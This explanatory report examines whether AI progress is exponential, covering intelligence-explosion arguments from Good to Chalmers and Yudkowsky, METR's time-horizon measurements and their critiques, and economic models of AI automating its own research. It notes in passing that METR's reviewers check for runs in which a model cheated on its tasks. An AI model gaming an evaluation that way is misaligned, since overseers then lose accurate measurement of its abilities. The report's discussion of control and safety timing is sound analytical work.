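# Whether AI progress is exponential, and what intelligence-explosion arguments imply for when safety measures must be in place

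## The intelligence-explosion argument and the question of timing

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help more than their predecessors did, until a few months bring as much progress as several years used to. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades it appeared mostly in science fiction and on internet forums. Leading AI companies now talk of giving AI systems more and more of the work of building their successors. According to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the companies both hope for and fear this prospect.

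The claim that AI progress is exponential is about the present, and researchers can check it with measurements. Good's argument concerns what happens to that growth once AI systems do much of the research and engineering that improves AI (AI R&D). Progress could be exponential today without ever leading to an intelligence explosion, and an explosion could still happen later even if progress today is slower than exponential.

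### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Spread out into steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, far surpass any human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
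4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the gains would keep getting larger, or keep arriving faster.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

If someone builds such a machine, steps 1 to 3 are hard to deny. Good omits step 4 and goes straight from step 3 to step 5, supported only by the word "unquestionably". As Ord points out, Good only implies that the design process repeats. Repetition alone would not be enough, because each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount, with little improvement overall.

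Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thought this was the most promising place to attack the argument, and gave an example of how it might fail, in which a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, those gains compound to a total of only about 21%. But the thesis does not have to hold forever to have dramatic results, since a hundred successive gains of 10% would multiply the starting level by nearly 14,000.

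Three years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the issue as one of returns on investment: if an AI system puts its cognitive work into improving AI, how much additional cognitive work does that make possible? Yudkowsky, an early and persistent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described three possibilities. Returns might shrink so fast that the process stalls, because many computing problems require exponentially more effort for each equal step of improvement. They might be just large enough to sustain steady compound growth, as they have been in the world economy for many decades. Or they might be far larger than anything in human history. Yudkowsky defended this last case on the ground that an AI system could use the gains from its discoveries to make its own brain bigger or faster, which humans have never been able to do.

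These are rival guesses about a quantity that Good never estimated. The logic of the 1965 passage cannot choose between them.

### Four shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In super-exponential growth the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. S-shaped growth begins like an exponential, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. All four start from 1 in the table.

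| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (adds 100% a year) | Super-exponential (adds 100% in the first year, 110% in the second, 120% in the third, and so on) | S-shaped (begins by nearly doubling each year; ceiling of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 21 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 128 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 895 | 204 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 7,268 | 506 |

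In year 4, the S-shaped quantity is 15.8 where an exponential predicts 16, and no real measurement of AI is precise enough to detect that difference. The difference is small because the simplest S-curve starts out almost exponential. Its quantity X grows at the rate kX(1 − X/K), where k sets the initial pace and K is the ceiling. Without the bracket, this is exponential growth. The bracket slows growth by only 1% when X is at 1% of the ceiling, and by half when X is at half the ceiling. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. The early super-exponential is nearly as hard to detect, since it is only 5% above the exponential after two years.

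Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. If we count doublings instead of units, the exponential column becomes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, which is a straight line. Chalmers similarly noted about Good's argument that if some measure of intelligence explodes, a rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one, almost certainly does not. "Exponential" therefore describes growth in a particular measure, and a claim that AI in general is growing exponentially is incomplete without a stated measure.

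Some writers use "explosion" to mean more than rapid growth. They mean a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. One common family of models produces such curves by assuming that X grows at the rate kXᵖ. Growth is linear if p is 0 and exponential if p is 1. If p is above 1, X reaches infinity in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. But Ord shows that super-exponential growth doesn't have to produce a singularity. If X grows at the rate X log X, its percentage growth rate rises without limit, yet X stays finite on every date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The modellers claim that such a curve might fit part of the path closely until some limit takes over.

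### From Good to the AI companies

The idea of an intelligence explosion is slightly older than the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists a 1951 text by Turing, who thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and a 1959 paper in which Good described the mechanism. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, then outlined how engineers might bring it about. They would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to a baby and then to a baby Newton, teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and cheaper design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted it.

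In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) put the feedback into equations. Artificial researchers would shorten the time it takes for the cost of computing to halve, and cheaper computing would allow more artificial researchers. The solution to the equations became infinite within years, which Solomonoff took as a sign that they would stop being valid before then. Chalmers later distinguished this "speed explosion", in which machines get faster, from Good's version, in which they get smarter; either could happen without the other.

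The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide public in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drove progress, it would create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and Chalmers's paper stated the argument with explicit premises that academic philosophers could dispute.

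The dates these authors predicted have a poor record. Good's date of 1978 proved wrong, as did his 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later disowned. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended. Chalmers was more cautious in 2010, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, especially those extrapolated from computer hardware. They don't test step 4, because nobody had built the machine the argument starts from.

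By 2026, AI companies were working towards that machine. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, had called the industry's building programme a bet on AI that makes better AI. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

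Good's argument began with a machine superior at everything, while the companies' version begins with systems that are very good at parts of AI R&D. Chalmers had already worked out what that version needs. Some ability, such as programming, must help create systems with more of the same ability, and it must be correlated with the other abilities people care about. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disputes that correlation, arguing that companies train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, especially code, and that better scores on these tasks need not bring the other skills self-improvement requires. Anthropic's mid-2026 account of its Claude models gives the objection some support. The models could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but lagged well behind them in choosing which goals to pursue.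 Whether that gap will last is an empirical question, and Anthropic saw early signs that it was narrowing.

### Terms that sources use differently

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which in turn contribute more. Humans may still do most of the work, whereas under full automation of AI R&D they do none of it. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. It is called a software intelligence explosion if better algorithms, data and code drive it while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

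In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn against treating these as stages that each lead to the next. Their economic models show that AI could do all the research without progress accelerating, if new ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits the loop. Acceleration can also begin before full automation, since their definition requires only that human labour stop growing, and it can end if the loop runs into a bottleneck. They also distinguish AI's ability to do research from its adoption. Companies may keep employing people after AI systems can do the research as well and as cheaply, because of regulation or slowness to change.

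Key terms in this debate have different meanings in different sources. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from slight AI assistance to complete autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and by that definition the company judged that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the term for something much weaker, after Anthropic reported signs of AI helping to speed up AI development. A reader of both might think the company had retreated, but the two pieces were using different definitions. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies too. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, so a tenfold acceleration that later levelled off would not qualify, though it would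 transform the field.

### Why the shape of growth matters for preparation

Good claimed that the ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end the quotation before it. The condition gave the argument a deadline from the start, because if control depends on the first such machine being docile, somebody has to know how to make it docile before switching it on.

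Safety measures take time to prepare because researchers have to develop tests, companies have to secure their systems, and governments have to pass laws and hire people to enforce them. Suppose a government orders a safeguard in year 4 of the table and needs two years to get it working. On the linear path, the quantity it wants to control goes from 5 to 7 in the meantime. On the exponential path, it quadruples, as it would during any other two-year delay, so planners could allow for a constant factor. On the super-exponential path, the factor increases, from six for a two-year delay starting in year 4 to eight for one starting in year 8. On the S-curve, the quantity rises less during the later delay because growth has begun to slow.

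Solomonoff discussed the social side of this in 1985. Past technologies usually spread slowly enough for people to gain some understanding of them, yet Solomonoff thought nuclear energy had still gone badly. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, fission power, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's advances arriving in a single year. Ord adds that AI-driven acceleration would probably speed up capability development more than it would speed up safety research or a company's own deliberations. It would also make the jump from one model to the next larger, removing the chance to learn from the harms caused by systems of intermediate power.

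Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Enrico Fermi had calculated which layer of uranium bricks would let the pile sustain itself. As the team drew out a control rod six inches at a time, the neutron count rose and levelled off after each step. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The doubling was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain the reaction by the same tiny margin, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky complained that nobody could calculate where the threshold lay for AI or how fast it would grow beyond it, as Fermi had for the pile.

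## Whether measured AI progress is exponential

The best-known evidence for exponential progress is a chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. The chart plots each model's release date against its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale, the leading models since 2019 lie close to a straight line, as they would if horizons grew exponentially. Critics have questioned both the measurements and the line fitted to them, and people who work on the chart have published some of the sharper objections.

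### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, using human time as the unit of difficulty. It isn't the length of time a model can work alone, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's procedure has four steps:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
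2. An AI model with suitable tools attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The task length at which that curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve in step 3 gives the probability of success as P = σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ, defined as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and P is one half. If β is 0.7 and the logarithms are to base 2, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

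Those percentages are averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The slope is the number of doublings per year.

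### The record since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, ranging from software actions that take a person a second to problems that take 16 hours. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time might have shortened to about four months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour. Kwa and colleagues attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A later version of the paper is titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

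In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR remeasured 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The long-run trend stayed the same, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time with the old 170 tasks | Doubling time with the new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
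| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend became steeper mostly because the tasks changed. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks were better overall but acknowledged that it was now measuring a slightly different quantity.

Within weeks, models were close to the limit of what the new set could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them by timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that were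 at least eight hours long.

On 20 November 2026 METR published results that included new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers can be checked. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month pace. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The update therefore confirms that growth has been faster than over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, but it doesn't show that the doubling time is still shrinking. Dividing 27 hours by Opus 4.6's 12 hours doesn't give a valid growth rate, because the tasks have changed.

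The November update also covered work that needs judgement, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

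### The same progress as a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines about 50 benchmarks into a single score for each of roughly 200 models. Those scores have risen roughly linearly rather than exponentially over time, with a somewhat steeper slope since 2024.

The ECI uses statistics similar to METR's. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 88% is two units above it, so the two models are three units apart. Epoch fits C, D and α to all the scores at once.

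METR's formula has log h where Epoch's has C, and log t where Epoch's has D, so ability in METR's model is the logarithm of the time horizon. It too has risen in roughly a straight line. The exponential curve appears when METR converts the logarithm back into hours. Three models from 2025 show how much the conversion matters. The percentages are from a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, and the horizons are METR's original estimates.

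| Model | Score on METR's tasks | Time horizon | Doublings above one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 66% | 94 minutes | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 138 minutes | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes | 8.2 |

A sceptic can accurately describe the step from o3 to Opus 4.5 as a gain of nine percentage points, even though the same test results also justify an enthusiast in calling it a tripling.

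The conversion from difficulty to time has an empirical basis. Each equal step in difficulty tends to multiply the time people need by a similar factor, so if a model steadily masters harder tasks, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human hours, will grow exponentially. The exponential pattern may therefore reflect how human effort varies with difficulty as much as anything inside the models.

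Treating hours as units of overall ability also leads to absurd results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve. If ability were proportional to hours, the update from 4.5 to 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The ECI's straight line is no better evidence that ability grows linearly. The size of an ECI point depends on Epoch's choice of the logistic function and on the assumption that every benchmark follows that curve. The units are also arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on Epoch's first version of the index and 150 on a later one.

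### Scales with real units

Hours, dollars and computing operations have a true zero, and doubling any of them has a meaning that doesn't depend on the test. So saying that growth on such a scale is exponential makes a narrow claim about the world.

Task length is a useful measure because employers already pay for work by the hour, but multiplying it by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing METR's straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. On this curve, difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

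This may explain part of the apparent acceleration. METR's January estimates put the time horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about five minutes, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, at about an hour. Much of that rise was through the easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, because the curve is steep again above 30 minutes.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance avoids this problem because the test stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Individual cases vary widely. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less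 than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with less than 50-fold at the average rate.

Falling costs show how fast existing abilities are getting cheaper, but not how fast the best models are improving. The cost of an ability affects how many AI systems a company can afford to run as researchers and how soon the ability spreads beyond the richest developers. A drop in cost can reflect any mix of cheaper chips, better algorithms and lower profit margins.

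The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance reflects algorithmic efficiency, without the effects of chip prices and profit margins. Models of the feedback loop usually rely on this quantity because AI researchers, human or artificial, improve it directly. Like cost, it depends on the benchmark. If developers train heavily for a test, the computation needed to pass it will fall faster than the computation needed for other work.

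Epoch AI's check for acceleration found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can train models by automated trial and error. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark whose set-up has not been a focus of such training, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Many new mathematics and coding benchmarks also arrived in 2024, just as developers began training models to reason step by step before answering. Tests that suit the newest models will make steady progress look like acceleration. METR's chart and the ECI could share this distortion, so their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems.

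### Fourteen tasks and rough timings

During 2025, the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours. METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length, as *How to game the METR plot* pointed out, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even without intending to, and one or two extra successes would move the estimate noticeably. A few failures could also lower it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it had failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

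The critique also suggested that the logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee replied that other curves produce the same trend. The employee said it arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' raw scores have improved at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated horizons without assuming any particular curve and found a similar trend with wider error margins.

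Later data support METR's trend more than its individual estimates. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, its estimate of growth since 2023 rose. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler in late November 2026, tested METR's assumption that human completion times are exact. Allowing for errors in those times, including the attempts in which people failed, changed doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would stay the same if an error shifted every horizon by the same factor, but not if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which could cause an error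 of the second kind.

The concern that developers train for the kind of work METR tests is harder to dismiss, because new tasks of the same kind don't address it. One of the original paper's main authors acknowledged it in a list of limitations published by METR nine months after the paper. Among the others were these:

- The error margins are wide. Opus 4.5's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.
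- Horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. They are similar in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world was about two minutes.
- The tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and none involves repeated exchanges with another person.
- A 50% success rate is too low for a lot of work. Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR has too few tasks to measure horizons at 99%.

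The author still defended the long-run slope and thought it mattered far more than any particular model's horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had looked for similar trends in other domains, including self-driving. It found comparable exponential growth, although time horizons differed widely between domains and the data were often weaker.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is large and widening. Naam compared horizons inferred from models' ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam addresses. A constant gap would also matter less than its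 size suggests, because with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short record, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling time will overstate how fast AI is improving at actual research.

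### An S-curve fitted to the same data

METR favors an exponential partly because it fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR set aside the S-curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because estimates of an S-curve's ceiling are very unstable when based only on the early part of the curve.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's growth in minutes per month peaked at its inflection point, 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was about 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

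Most of the disagreement comes from how errors are measured. Ge and colleagues measured them in minutes, so the few recent models with long horizons largely determined the curve. METR measures them on a logarithmic scale, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for a horizon of three seconds and one of three hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this difference made the comparison unfair, that their curve had an extra parameter, and that they had tested it only on the data used to fit it.

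Their S-curve soon proved wrong. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which was around June 2025 here. METR's time-horizon estimates for models released around then were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling must have been about three and a half hours. METR's December estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that, but its error margin was wide enough to leave doubt. For Opus 4.6, even the lower bound was 5.3 hours, clearly above the ceiling. Extrapolating the exponential would have worked better. Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of 27 hours, though based on different tasks, suggests that this was too low.

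Ge and colleagues also had another model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for the gains from training it to reason. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning gains. This model's forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then level off. The November update shows no levelling off, but it came only a few months after the two forecasts were expected to diverge.

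The reasoning behind the model can hold even if its forecast is wrong. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially while new ones keep arriving, then flattens after the last. On this view, past exponential growth came from a series of technologies, each taking over as gains from the previous one slowed. Extrapolating the trend assumes that another will arrive in time, and a good fit to past horizons gives no evidence about whether it will.

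### How far the line can be extended

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested the wider range of possibilities. It used a model that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and fitted four paths to the January 2026 data: exponential, two that allow faster-than-exponential growth, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts were far apart:

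| Path | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (super-exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (can be super-exponential) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

A commenter involved in METR's work objected that including the earlier models, going back to 2019, would probably favour the exponential or something slightly faster. The post's author added them and found that the four paths still fitted about equally well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Fitting it to the data barely changed the initially assumed range of dates, so the data contain almost no information about whether or when such a singularity would occur.

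METR's November results can't yet settle the question, because the new tasks break the continuity of the series and a horizon of 27 hours is well short of the lengths at which the paths differ most. A shorter doubling time than in 2019 to 2025 is still evidence against a single unchanging exponential over the whole period. It is equally consistent with steadily accelerating growth and with a one-off step in 2024, when developers began training models to reason. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

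Forecasts depend heavily on whether the acceleration continues. According to the METR author's list of limitations, changing one setting in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The setting controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and the author thought there was little data on it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

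The measurements are good evidence that the length of well-specified software tasks AI can complete has grown rapidly, and that the doubling time has been shorter since about 2024. They are much weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, where METR still finds clear weaknesses. Over the next year or so, an exponential is a reasonable default because it has done better than the S-curve proposed as an alternative. For horizons of months or years, the past data are consistent with levelling off, steady doubling or acceleration, and choosing between them requires evidence about what causes the growth.

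## When AI that improves AI would speed up progress

AI improves largely because people do research on it, and research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easy ideas. If AI systems do the research instead, each improvement enlarges the research workforce and also makes the next improvement harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. Most recent attempts to compare them use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

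### The Jones model

Jones was explaining productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to AI software, the equation is:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency. When it doubles, the same result takes half as much computation.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, adjusted for how fast and how good they are.
- λ (lambda) is the payoff from adding researchers at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.
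- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and the research team stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

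Steady growth therefore requires an ever larger research effort. In the US economy, research inputs grew by about 5.2% a year from 1948 to 2014, while productivity grew by only 1.4%, according to data that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed in *Estimating Idea Production*.

### What changes when AI systems do the research

Improving algorithms increases the number of AI researchers, but doesn't by itself increase the number of human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through the case in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures the efficiency of running finished models, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort E is then proportional to A, or E = kA, where k is a constant.

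The argument is weaker if A measures training efficiency, because developers then get more capable systems rather than more of them. In that case, E = kA holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption that Chan and colleagues acknowledge is questionable.

Substituting kA for E in the growth rate gives k^λ · A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because new ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort.

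If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last because the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the help from better AI. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and progress accelerates without any new chips or people. That can't continue forever, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

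Good's missing step, that successive gains keep getting larger or faster, is therefore true in this model when r exceeds 1 and false otherwise.

### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three fields of AI. These values give an r of about 1.39. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone have been taking to double training efficiency. Since λ − β is 0.39, each later doubling takes about 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before.

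| Doubling | Length (months) | Total time (months) | Efficiency compared with the start | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, enough to fit a year's progress at the original pace into about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late, since progress is still less than four times as fast after 14 months. If the doublings continued on the same pattern, infinitely many would occur within the first 19 months, which is one reason not to trust the equation far beyond the end of the table.

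The 17-month figure depends on λ − β, which is hard to estimate from historical data. Erdil and colleagues explain that when research effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially, many pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit the data equally well. In the US productivity data, the two series move together so closely that 67 annual observations are about as useful as three for separating λ from β.

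The λ value of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's model rules out values above 1. If r stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1 and about 32 months with a λ of 0.7. Those times are longer but would still leave governments very little time.

The size of r matters more. Suppose r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, with λ at 1 and the same first doubling. The tenfold speed-up would then take more than seven years and 51 doublings of efficiency. By that point software would need about two quadrillion times less computation than at the start, and it would probably have reached some limit long before. So with r just above 1, progress would accelerate, but too slowly for most people to call it an explosion.

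A value below 1 doesn't rule out a dramatic burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day, so those chips could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so full automation could multiply research effort a thousandfold or more.

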